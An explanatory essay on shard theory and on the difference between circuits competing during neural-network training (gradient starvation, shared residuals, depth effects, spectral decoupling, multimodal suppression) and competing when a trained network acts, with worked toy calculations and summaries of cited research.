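# Competition among circuits during training and competition when the trained network acts

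## Competition in learning and competition in acting

A neural network learns through many small corrections, and it can acquire several methods of handling the same situation. Researchers who study how AI systems come to have goals often describe these methods as competing, which can mean two things. Methods can compete during training, which affects what the network ends up containing. They can also compete each time the trained network acts, which affects only what it does on that occasion. Shard theory, a 2022 proposal by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner about how reward gives rise to values, involves both kinds of competition, and discussions of it easily shift from one to the other.

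### How a network computes and learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, combines them by multiplication and addition according to the weights, passes the results through simple nonlinear functions, and repeats this over several layers until it produces an output. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it does not change the weights. Researchers can sometimes identify a circuit, which is a set of weights and units that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as detecting a curve in an image or copying a word from earlier in a text.

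When the network has to choose among options, its last layer gives each option an unnormalised score, a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Two options with logits 2 and 1 get probabilities of about 73% and 27%, since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$. The probabilities must sum to one, so raising one option's logit lowers the probability of all the others.

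Training changes a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from what the trainer wanted. The gradient gives the direction and relative size of the changes to all the weights that together reduce the loss fastest. For example, a network with one weight $w = 0.5$ and output $wx$ outputs 1 on the input $x = 2$. If the target is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 2, and it falls at a rate of 4 per unit of increase in $w$ (the error of 2 times the input of 2). With a step size of 0.1, the weight increases by 0.4 to 0.9, which raises the output to 1.8 and reduces the loss to 0.72. The next step will be smaller because the error is smaller. Training a large network repeats this process for all its weights, over many examples and many thousands of steps.

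In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the right answer. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the term, assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected value of

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where $R$ is the reward at each later moment and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.81. The policy can itself be a neural network that takes in a state and gives a logit for each action. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions Proximal Policy Optimisation as one common algorithm for training such networks. Algorithms of this family raise the probability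 of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the probability of those that turned out worse. Many computations inside the network will have been running before a reward arrived, and the rule by which the algorithm decides which of them to strengthen or weaken goes by the name of credit assignment.

David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an early overview of the theory, treats supervised learning, where each example comes with its correct answer, as the special case of reinforcement learning in which a model's outputs have no effect on what it observes later. If that is right, we can learn something about agents from experiments on supervised networks, though these experiments leave out how an agent's actions change its later training data.

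### Juice, lollipops and bids

Pope and Turner use humans as the main case for their theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoc, describes values in this theory as influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement events and activated by context.

Pope and Turner's standard example is a baby learning to seek juice. The baby, moving more or less at random, happens to get juice into its mouth. The taste of sugar activates reward circuitry that the baby was born with, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the taste. The next time the baby sees juice, those computations activate more readily and move the baby towards it, which leads to more juice and more strengthening. After enough repetitions, the baby has what Pope and Turner call a juice shard. Jacob Drori's *LLMs linearly represent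 the accuracy of their next-token predictions* quotes their definition of a shard: "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events".

Udell uses the same lollipop example and explains the mechanism in more detail. The inborn rule for credit assignment has to be crude, because it can't recognise lollipops. It might strengthen every computation that started in the 30 seconds before the reward. Such a rule also strengthens irrelevant computations, such as one that produces a random leg twitch. Later rewards don't keep strengthening the twitch, because it doesn't reliably lead to sugar. A computation that responds to a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field does lead to sugar, so it accumulates what Udell calls "staying power". Computations can also chain together. If crying brings an adult who holds the lollipop close enough to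 grab, the reward strengthens both the crying and the grabbing. Udell thinks typical shards are assemblies of many simple circuits built up in this way.

After learning has given the child many shards, such as one for juice, one for the company of adults and one for toys, these compete to influence what it does. Only some of them activate in a given situation. Pope and Turner describe the active ones as bidding for plans. They influence a planner, the part of the agent that comes up with courses of action and chooses one, in ways that reinforcement has shaped. If recalling juice has tended to lead to a plan to get juice, the juice shard will come to raise that memory at suitable moments. The shard doesn't need to do any planning itself, and a simple one may be hardly more than a reflex. A baby that faces both an interesting adult and a bottle may turn back and forth between them, as each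 shard in turn has the greater influence.

Shard theory's account combines two claims. The first is that reward builds separate, context-dependent computations and determines their strength. The second is that these computations compete when the agent makes a decision. Both appear in the definition of a shard, where "downstream of similar historical reinforcement events" concerns how the weights formed and "contextually activated" concerns what happens on a particular input. Either claim could be true without the other. Reward might build separate circuits that never conflict because no situation activates two of them at once. A language model trained only to imitate text might contain circuits that conflict on many inputs, even though it never received a reward. Leon Lang's *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023) recommends, more generally, treating shard theory as a set of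 related claims and judging each separately.

The claim about acting is less specific than the claim about learning. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, wrote in December 2022 that, as far as he could tell, shard theory makes no specific claims about what form the bids take, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. He also found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. This is a serious gap, because without a rule for combining bids, almost any behaviour is compatible with some assignment of bids.

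In January 2023, the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge asked what it would mean for shards to compete inside a neural network. He tentatively suggested that they compete during the forward pass, but he also took seriously the possibility that a network has no separate circuits to compete. It might instead be one big circuit, so tightly connected that every reward shifts the probabilities of all actions a little by changing everything a little. It would then make no sense to say that one circuit beat another. Any definition of competition between circuits therefore assumes that the network has at least partly separable circuits, and experiments are needed to determine whether a given network does.

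Drori's notes suggest one way to define shards precisely enough to look for them. He would record the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's weights, then train a sparse autoencoder on them. A sparse autoencoder breaks a large collection of vectors down into a limited set of recurring directions, using only a few for each vector. Each recurring direction of weight change would count as a shard. He calls his choices somewhat arbitrary and reports no experiment. The method identifies shards only by their history in training, so a researcher could list all of an agent's shards and still not know whether or how they compete when the agent acts.

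### Two meanings of "compete"

Training competition occurs when the growth of one circuit reduces the growth of another, or causes it to decay, as the weights change. This happens over many gradient steps, often over the whole of training. The losing circuit stays weak, shrinks, or never forms. One cause is gradient starvation, in which a feature that the network learns early leaves too little error for it to learn other useful features.

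Circuits that can do the same job don't always compete, and how much they do depends on which parts they share. One example is the induction head, a circuit in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. It looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it now. The circuit needs two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in different layers, so a transformer with three layers and one head in each can build it in three ways. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that a randomly initialised model of this kind must converge to one of the three or to a composition of them, and examines how two of the starting weights influence which. The outcome was hard to predict from how large each circuit's units started out. As the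 two weights varied, the winner switched abruptly between some pairs of circuits but not between one other pair, whose circuits cooperate because they share a component.

The winner need not be the better circuit, either. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes what its authors call a kinetic competition, meaning one that speed decides. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of the predictions of two subcircuits,

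$$\hat\pi = \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b,$$

where the gate $\vartheta$ is itself something the network learns. If the two subcircuits use different weights, the gradient for $a$ carries the factor $\vartheta$ and the gradient for $b$ carries the factor $1-\vartheta$. At $\vartheta = 0.8$, the factor for $a$ is four times the factor for $b$. Now let the gate adapt faster than the subcircuits do. Whichever subcircuit predicts slightly better early on gets a larger share of the mixture and with it a larger share of the gradient, so it improves faster and gains more of the mixture still. It can win in this way even if its rival would have predicted better after full training.

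To test this, the researchers slowed the learning of one subcircuit, which generalises, by reweighting its gradient. This moved the boundary between the training conditions that produced the subcircuit and those that didn't. Speeding up a rival subcircuit that memorises moved the boundary in the same direction. Reweighting the gradient doesn't change how the network computes an answer from given weights, so the first shift must have come from the learning process. The experiment directly demonstrates competition during training, though only in a small network on an artificial task.

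The other kind, inference competition, occurs when active circuits push a network with fixed weights towards incompatible outputs on the same input. ("Inference" is the usual machine learning term for running a trained network.) A single forward pass decides the output, although an agent that acts many times in a row may repeat the competition at each step. The losing circuit has too little effect to determine the output, or none at all, and its weights stay the same.

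Udell gives the example of a drinker who alternates between bingeing and carefully avoiding the bar. On his reading, a coalition of other shards keeps the drinking shard in check by steering the drinker away from anything to do with alcohol, but when something to do with alcohol appears anyway, the drinking shard activates and takes over. The drinking shard stays intact throughout, even though it loses on most days.

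The kinetic competition shows that competition in learning and competition in acting can be entangled, since the gate that weighs two predictions in the forward pass also divides the gradient between them. But an engineer can impose one without the other. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) uses a rule that keeps only the most strongly responding module in each layer active and sets the outputs of the rest to zero. In the main setting, this rule applies both during training and afterwards, so only the selected module receives a gradient from the classification task. In the control setting, all the modules stay active throughout training, and the rule applies only at inference. The researchers explain that this dense training can produce modules that look specialised, because their response strengths vary with the class of the input, but that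 don't work independently of the rest of the layer. The resulting network therefore differs depending on whether the modules competed for gradients as well as outputs. The designers built in this competition, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks develop anything like it.

### Absent or outvoted

The difference matters most when predicting what a network will do in an untested situation. A heuristic that lost in training may be absent from the network, but one that loses at inference is still there and may win on another input.

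Suppose an agent can either reach for juice or turn to an adult who is always in the room. The numbers here are invented. In both agents we compare, a juice circuit adds 2 to the logit for reaching when the bottle is in full view, 0.5 when it is half hidden, and 0 when it is out of sight. In the first agent, an adult circuit also adds 1 to the logit for turning in all three cases. In the second agent, the adult circuit lost the competition during training and never formed, so it adds nothing.

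| Bottle | Chance of reaching, adult circuit present | Chance of reaching, adult circuit absent |
|---|---|---|
| In full view | 73% | 88% |
| Half hidden | 38% | 62% |
| Out of sight | 27% | 50% |

If each agent takes the action with the higher score, the two behave identically as long as the bottle is in full view, so someone who has only watched them under that condition can't tell them apart. When half the bottle is hidden, the first agent turns to the adult while the second still reaches for the juice, even though no weight has changed in either.

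In practice, circuits lose in training to varying degrees. A circuit that training left small still adds a little to the logits, and further training might enlarge it. Whether a circuit weakens after being repeatedly outweighed when the network acts also depends on training, since a forward pass alone doesn't change any weights.

Some hopes for shard theory depend on whether a circuit loses during training or only when the trained network acts. Udell argues that even partial success in alignment would be very valuable. If training gives an agent some shards that care about human values, among many that don't, those shards will bargain on our behalf as the agent becomes more capable, and even a small share of the influence could be worth having. This argument is about inference competition, and it assumes that the human-value shards survived training competition. An unwanted heuristic raises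 the opposite concern, because its circuit may also have survived training. If a developer no longer sees the bad behaviour, the circuit may only be losing on the inputs the developer has tried.

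## How circuits compete for the gradient

A network usually adds its circuits' outputs together, and the loss depends only on the total. The gradient for each circuit therefore depends on how far the combined output is from the target, so two circuits can affect each other's growth even if they share no weights.

### One residual for both circuits

Suppose the output is $y = f_1 + f_2$, where each circuit's contribution $f_i$ depends on weights $\theta_i$ of its own. With target $t$ and half the squared error as the loss, gradient descent changes the weights of circuit $i$ in proportion to

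$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = (t-y)\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The factor $t-y$ is the residual, the part of the target that the output does not yet match. It is the same for both circuits, so when one circuit shrinks it, the other circuit's gradient shrinks too.

In a toy example, the target is 1 and the output is $y = 2w_1 + w_2$, with both weights starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1. At the first step the residual is 1, so $w_1$ rises by 0.2 and $w_2$ by 0.1, and the output becomes 0.5. This halves the residual, so the next changes are half as large (0.1 and 0.05), and they halve again at each later step. The weights converge to $w_1 = 0.4$ and $w_2 = 0.2$, so the first circuit contributes 0.8 of the output and the second 0.2.

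If the first weight had stayed fixed at 0, the second would have risen to 1 and produced the whole output. Training would have been slower, because the residual would have shrunk by only a tenth at each step. When the two weights train together, the second stops at 0.2. The loss is then zero, so further training on the same data changes nothing.

The input scales differ by a factor of two, but the contributions differ by a factor of four, because a larger scale increases both the weight's gradient and the effect of each unit of weight on the output.

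### Why depth widens the gap

Circuits in real networks run through several layers, so their contributions behave more like products of weights. Replace $w_1$ with a product $p_1$ of two equal weights, do the same for $w_2$, and start each product at 0.001. The gradient for one weight in a pair is now proportional to the other weight in the pair. For very small steps, with $r$ for the residual, this gives

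$$\frac{dp_1}{dt} = 4\,r\,p_1, \qquad \frac{dp_2}{dt} = 2\,r\,p_2.$$

Each product grows at a rate proportional to its own size, and the proportional rate for $p_1$ is twice that for $p_2$. The factor by which $p_1$ has grown is therefore always the square of the factor by which $p_2$ has grown, however the residual changes. Training ends when $2p_1 + p_2 = 1$. By then $p_1$ has grown about 489-fold and $p_2$ about 22-fold, so the first circuit contributes about 0.978 and the second about 0.022. Smaller starting values make the contributions more unequal. If both products begin at one millionth, the second circuit's final contribution is about 0.0007.

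Depth also magnifies a head start between circuits that are otherwise identical. If a circuit's contribution $s$ is the product of $L$ equal weights, it grows at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = L\,r\,s^{\,2-2/L}.$$

The table gives the final contributions, again from a toy calculation with target 1, of two such circuits that start at 0.002 and 0.001.

| Weights in each circuit | Started at 0.002 | Started at 0.001 |
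|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

With one weight each, the circuits grow by equal amounts, so the two-to-one head start soon becomes negligible. With two weights each, the ratio stays at two to one. With three, growth is faster than proportional to a circuit's current strength, so the leading circuit accounts for nearly all of the growth.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, start from this result, which earlier researchers derived for linear networks with parallel paths. (The exponent $L-1$ in their formula for the relative growth of two paths applies to the individual weights in the paths. For the paths' contributions, the exponent is $2-2/L$.) If the paths differ in depth, the shallower one learns faster and absorbs the signal. All of this assumes very small steps, and Kim and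 Lee show that larger steps can undo it.

Their argument turns on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around a solution. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can't settle where the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, because every step then overshoots by more than it corrects. For paths of depth $L$ that contribute $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, the sharpness is

$$\lambda = L\sum_h \sigma_h^{\,2-2/L}.$$

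For two paths of depth 20 and a target of 1, the sharpness is 20 if one path carries the whole signal and about 10.7 if they share it equally. At a step size between roughly 0.10 and 0.19, training therefore can't settle at the one-sided solution but can settle at the equal one. In Kim and Lee's simulations, training at such step sizes first concentrated the signal in one path and then began to oscillate, which moved part of the signal back to the other path. They saw the same in a small nonlinear network with three layers. The effect requires paths of more than two layers, and at intermediate step sizes it stops at a partial balance. Still, the extreme outcomes in the table result partly from assuming tiny steps.

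*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes a race between pathways in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs). The pathway that uses all the available features and responds to every data point learns fastest. Once it has finished learning, the residual no longer correlates with the features that indicate context, so a separate pathway built on those features alone would have nothing to learn from.

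### Gradient starvation

Networks that sort inputs into classes usually train with a different loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. With two classes and a margin $m$ (the logit in favour of the right class), the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and the gradient on the margin has the size

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This quantity acts as the residual. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. It never reaches zero, but an example the network already classifies confidently contributes very little to learning.

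Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the name gradient starvation to what follows from this. (*Gradient starvation* also has an unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning for language models, where, as in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), a prompt yields no gradient because the sampled answers all fail or all pass.) They considered a class in which every example contains one feature and a fraction $\lambda$ also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so each is a perfect sign of the label. If $a$ and $b$ are the strengths with which a neuron has learned the two features, and $z$ is the weight from that neuron to the output, then

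$$\frac{db}{dt} = \frac{\lambda z}{1+e^{z(a+b)}}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{db}{dt} + \frac{(1-\lambda)z}{1+e^{za}}.$$

The second feature gains only from examples that contain the first one too, and there $a$ has already enlarged the denominator. The first feature gains from these examples and from all the others. If training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$, then its confidence on an input that contains only the second feature is at most

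$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\lambda\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)}.$$

With a stopping point of 99.99%, the limit is 72% for a second feature present in a tenth of the examples and 52%, barely above chance, for one present in a hundredth. The proof requires strong assumptions, including that examples from different classes activate different neurons from the start.

To test the idea on images, the same researchers brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs. A standard network scored 100% on the training images and on test images altered the same way, but 43.2% on unaltered test images. They attributed the low score to frequency, since every photograph had the brightness cue while whiskers and outlines appear less regularly. But brightness is also much easier to compute than shape, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It also doesn't show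 that the network lacked shape circuits, because a network with shape circuits too weak to outweigh brightness would score just as badly.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a more general theory, in which a feature's strength matters as well as its frequency. In their introductory example, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units has to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. When the crescents interlock, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. If a slight shift opens a narrow vertical gap between the groups, the network learns to use only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training didn't help, nor did another optimiser or the usual regularisation methods, such as weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

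The theory concerns very wide networks, whose outputs are approximately linear in their weights. For each training example, one can record how much each weight affects the output, reversing the sign for one of the two classes. This gives a matrix with a row for every example and a column for every weight. A standard decomposition splits it into perpendicular directions, which are the features. Feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$, and the trained network has a response $z_j^*$ to it. By definition, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

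$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that making feature $i$ stronger lowers the network's final response to feature $j$. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens with cross-entropy whenever two features differ in strength and the examples mix them slightly.

The reason lies in the form of the solution. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the weights, where $\lambda$ now sets the size of the penalty, the final weights are

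$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the gradient of the output on example $i$, $y_i$ is its label (+1 or −1) and $\alpha_i$ is the error factor given above. The solution is thus a sum over the training examples, each counted according to the error that remains on it. A strong feature drives down $\alpha_i$ on the examples that contain it. Those examples then count for less, and so does every weaker feature in them.

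The theorem describes where training ends. The penalised problem for a linear model has only one optimum, so the order in which the network learned the features does not affect it. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that Pezeshki and colleagues prove the final response is smaller but do not explicitly show that gradients shrink during training. The 2026 paper's experiments use images in which texture matters most. Networks learned from a few coarse, low-frequency components of these images, even though the many fine components predicted the label better. The networks were able to learn the fine components, and did so when the researchers removed the coarse ones from the training images.

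### Spectral decoupling

The formula for $\theta^*$ suggests a remedy, which Pezeshki and colleagues call spectral decoupling. It replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the logits $\hat y_i$:

$$L = \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\hat y_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat y_i^2.$$

A network can lower its loss on an example by relying more heavily on a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also enlarges the logits of all other examples with that feature, which increases the penalty. In the linearised theory with this penalty, each example's error factor no longer depends on the other examples, and all examples settle at the same margin. With $\lambda = 0.01$, this margin is about 3.4, which corresponds to a confidence of about 97%.

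But the penalty can't balance circuits that the data never separate. In the toy calculation with output $2w_1 + w_2$, the two circuits respond together on every input, so this theory counts them as a single feature. A penalty on the logit would change the logit at which training stops but leave the ratio of the contributions at four to one.

Pezeshki and colleagues compared the method with ordinary cross-entropy training on several image tasks.

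| Accuracy on | Cross-entropy alone | With the logit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), ordinary test images | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, images altered to mislead the network | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds), ordinary test images | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100, images altered to mislead the network | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Coloured digits, colour cue reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
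| Hair colour in celebrity photographs, average | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| Hair colour, worst-scoring group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

The experiment with coloured digits reveals the most about the mechanism. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so no method could be expected to score above 75%. Colour matched the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. When the researchers showed the trained networks coloured images without any digit, the ordinary network and the network trained with the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour cue. But only the ordinary network was completely certain of its answers. In the network with the penalty, a digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. The penalty changed what the network learned in training, and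 the benefit appeared at test time when the two learned cues favoured different answers.

These results should be discounted somewhat. The researchers chose the settings for the coloured digits by looking at the test data, as was standard for that task, and switched the penalty on only at step 450 of 2,000. They point out that ordinary overfitting began at the same step, so a developer might be able to choose it without the test data. For the celebrity photographs, they used a variant of the penalty with four adjustable numbers, which they chose to get the best result on the worst-scoring group. Blond men, the rarest group in that task, made up only 0.85% of the training examples. A competing method that receives the group labels during training reached 87.8% on the worst-scoring group. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021), by another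 team, applied both variants of the penalty to medical images. It tuned the simple variant on separate validation images, but in one experiment it tuned the four-number variant directly on the test images.

These experiments support the remedy, but they don't test the theorem, because they all used ordinary networks rather than the very wide ones the theory describes.

### Two senses, one loss

Networks with several kinds of input allow a cleaner test, because each input has its own encoder, which researchers can train both alone and with the others. In a common design called late fusion, each encoder produces logits and the network adds them. *Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers* (2021) works out the updates for this design and finds that the encoders influence each other only through the shared logit, as in the derivation above. If the stronger input alone is enough for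 nearly perfect training accuracy, the loss converges while the weaker encoder is still poor. When the researchers tested jointly trained video encoders without the other input, none exceeded 40% accuracy, even on the training data.

How far an encoder falls behind depends on how the network combines the two inputs. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) reports tests of two encoders trained together to recognize human actions in video. One encoder received still frames, and the other received the motion between frames. After joint training, the researchers fitted a simple linear classifier to each encoder separately. The motion encoder scored 48.1% when the network combined the inputs linearly, 7.7% when it used an attention mechanism, and 65.0% with a method that slows down the stronger encoder during training. The frame encoder scored between 73% and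 76% in all three cases.

*Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests whether an encoder is weak because its input is less informative. It trains three existing models first on colour images, then on depth images, and then on both. The models acquired similar amounts of information from each input alone, as measured by how sensitive the output is to the weights. When the models trained on both, one input suppressed the other in all three, even though the suppressed input performed well alone. The suppression must therefore come from the joint training.

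According to *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), which input a network learns first is independent of how much each would lower the loss. In the paper's toy task, the network first learned the input that lowered the loss less. Practitioners had also noticed that a network with only the best single input can outperform one trained jointly on that input and others, and *Modality Competition* (2022) gives a theoretical account of this.

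The point in training at which the imbalance arises also matters. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found that early training determines how deep networks combine two sources, even when the sources are as similar as the two images of a stereo pair. It also concludes that results for wide, shallow networks don't carry over to deep ones, which is a reason for caution about linear theories.

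### A gradient can vanish while the error is large

In transformers, a circuit can go without a gradient even though the residual is still large. An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a score $s$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $A$. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, point out that the gradient on the score of a position is proportional to the weight that position already has. If a head has learned to attend to punctuation and similar surface markers, then for the position with the relevant meaning

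$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{\text{sem}}}\right| \propto A_{\text{sem}} \approx e^{-(s_{\text{syn}}-s_{\text{sem}})}.$$

If another position's attention score is 5 higher than the meaningful position's, the meaningful position gets less than 1% of the attention and a correspondingly small gradient, no matter how wrong the output is.

Zhao and Du trained a small transformer on artificial program code. At first the gradients on the variable names stayed low although the loss was high. Later these gradients rose abruptly, the head's attention moved from the surface markers to the variables, and accuracy increased. The early attention to surface markers delayed attention to the variables but did not prevent it. Zhao and Du call this gradient starvation, but it differs from starvation through a shared residual, in which the loss is already low and the network may never learn the second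 feature.

Zhao and Du's analysis also contains a case of the shared residual. Attention heads in the same layer add their outputs together, so the first head to pick up a dependency reduces the error left for the other heads to learn from. According to their derivation, this confines the function to a few heads.

### When the second feature still gets a gradient

Starvation requires the first feature to remove the error on the same examples the second would have learned from. If some examples contain only the second feature, their residual stays large. In the toy calculation with output $2w_1 + w_2$, if the first input is missing from half of the examples, $w_2$ must reach 1 to fit them. Fitting the other half then requires $2w_1 + 1 = 1$, so $w_1$ must return to 0. The first circuit grows at first and then decays, and the second takes over completely. Under cross-entropy, which sets no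 upper limit on the output, the first circuit would not have to shrink. Tachet des Combes and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because the second feature never occurs alone in their training data.

Examples on which the first feature gives the wrong answer have an even stronger effect, as Chou and Hoang (2026) found with small transformers in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. Each input was a list of five numbers, and the right answer was whether their sum was odd. A shortcut, whether the largest number was odd, agreed with the right answer in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training examples. More networks learned the true rule when the shortcut was more reliable. Of 30 two-layer networks with two attention heads in each layer, none learned it at 50%, 13 did at 70%, and 23 did at 90%. Chou and Hoang's explanation is that the shortcut soon fits the examples on which it works, so their gradients vanish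 and the examples on which it fails dominate the remaining gradient. At the end of training at 90%, these exceptions produced on average about 17 times as much gradient as the other examples.

A large gradient wasn't enough, though. In networks with one layer and one head, the exceptions produced about nine times as much gradient, but none of the 30 networks learned the rule. Ten had learned it when the shortcut agreed with the answer 50% of the time, so these networks were able to represent it. Starvation can't explain the failures at 50%, because a shortcut that is right half the time doesn't reduce the error. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational. They also counted a network as successful if it got every exception right at any accuracy measurement, even if it later lost the ability.

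Two features also don't starve each other when the task needs both. Suppose the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of two switches is on, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither switch alone predicts the answer better than chance, so a circuit that reads only one can't deprive the other of a gradient by reducing the residual. A third, simpler cue can still starve the combination of the two. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) reviews several studies of such conflicts, including LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of how stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, prioritises a shortcut over a rule of this kind.

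### Separate errors for separate circuits

Circuits compete for a residual only because one loss applies to their combined output. If each circuit in the toy calculation had its own loss, $w_1$ would go to 0.5 and $w_2$ to 1, and each circuit would produce the full target by itself. The network would then have to average the two outputs or use only one of them instead of adding them.

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton drew this contrast in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). Their system consists of several small networks, the experts, and a gating network that gives expert $i$ a share $p_i$, with all the shares adding up to one. If $d$ is the desired output and $o_i$ the output of expert $i$, one possible error applies to the blend of all the experts:

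$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big\lVert d - \sum_i p_i\, o_i \Big\rVert^2.$$

The alternative compares each expert with the target separately and then averages the errors:

$$E_{\text{separate}} = \sum_i p_i\,\lVert d - o_i\rVert^2.$$

If the target is 1 and two experts with equal shares output 1.6 and 0.4, their blend is exactly 1. The blended error is then zero and neither expert changes, although both are wrong. The separate error is 0.36, and its gradient moves both experts towards 1. Under the blended error, each expert learns to fit the residual left by the others, so whenever one expert changes, the others have a new residual to fit. This makes the experts cooperate, and many end up contributing to every answer. Under the separate error, each expert has to produce the whole answer on the examples it handles, and the gating network learns to give a larger share to the expert that does better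 on them.

Jacobs and his colleagues preferred a third version for training:

$$E = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\frac12\lVert d-o_i\rVert^2}.$$

The third formula favours whichever expert is already closest to the target. Suppose two experts with equal shares miss by 0.5 and by 2. Under the averaged separate errors, the expert that misses by 2 gets four times as much gradient. Under the third formula, each expert's gradient is its miss multiplied by its part of the sum, which is about 87% for the better expert and 13% for the worse, so the better expert gets the larger gradient (0.43 against 0.27). The experts compete over how much each learns from an example instead of competing for a residual, much as the two subcircuits with a learned gate did in the kinetic competition described earlier.

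Researchers can also keep the summed output and add a separate loss for each circuit. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) tried this with networks that combine several kinds of data about connected items. It also tracked the gradients throughout training, which the 2020 theory had not done. Even when each kind of data had its own route to the output, the gradient for images, the weaker kind, rose briefly and then collapsed as the stronger kind reduced the shared error. When each kind also had its own loss, the gradient for images persisted.

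## Which circuits receive credit

How a training update changes a circuit depends on the direction in which the circuit pushed the output and, in reinforcement learning, on which action the agent sampled and how well it turned out. The common shorthand that reinforcement learning reinforces whichever circuit fires leaves out these factors. It implies that a circuit controlling an agent's early behaviour grows simply by being active, while an inactive rival stays unchanged.

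### Activity times error

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works backwards from the output to every weight in the network. For the weight $w_{ij}$ from unit $i$ to unit $j$, it gives the change

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, h_i\, \delta_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the step size), $h_i$ is the activity of the sending unit, and $\delta_j$ is the error at the receiving unit, meaning how much the loss would fall per unit of increase in that unit's input. At the output, with squared error, $\delta$ is the residual. Further back, it is

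$$\delta_i = g'(a_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

where $g'(a_i)$ is the slope of unit $i$'s response to its input.

When a rectified linear unit outputs zero on an example, that example does not change the unit's weights. The outgoing weights get no gradient because the unit's activity is zero, and the incoming weights get none because its slope is zero.

Whether a unit gains depends on more than its activity. In a toy calculation, four units feed one output, the target is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The output starts at 0.2, so the residual is 0.8.

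| Unit | Activity | Outgoing weight before | Outgoing weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the output up | 1 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Pushes the output down | 1 | −0.40 | −0.32 |
| Silent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Active but without effect | 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The same correction of 0.08 strengthens the unit that pushed up and weakens the unit that pushed down, although both were equally active. With a target of −1, the correction would be −0.12 and the effects would reverse. The unit in the last row had no influence on the output, but it gained a connection because it was active while the output was too low.

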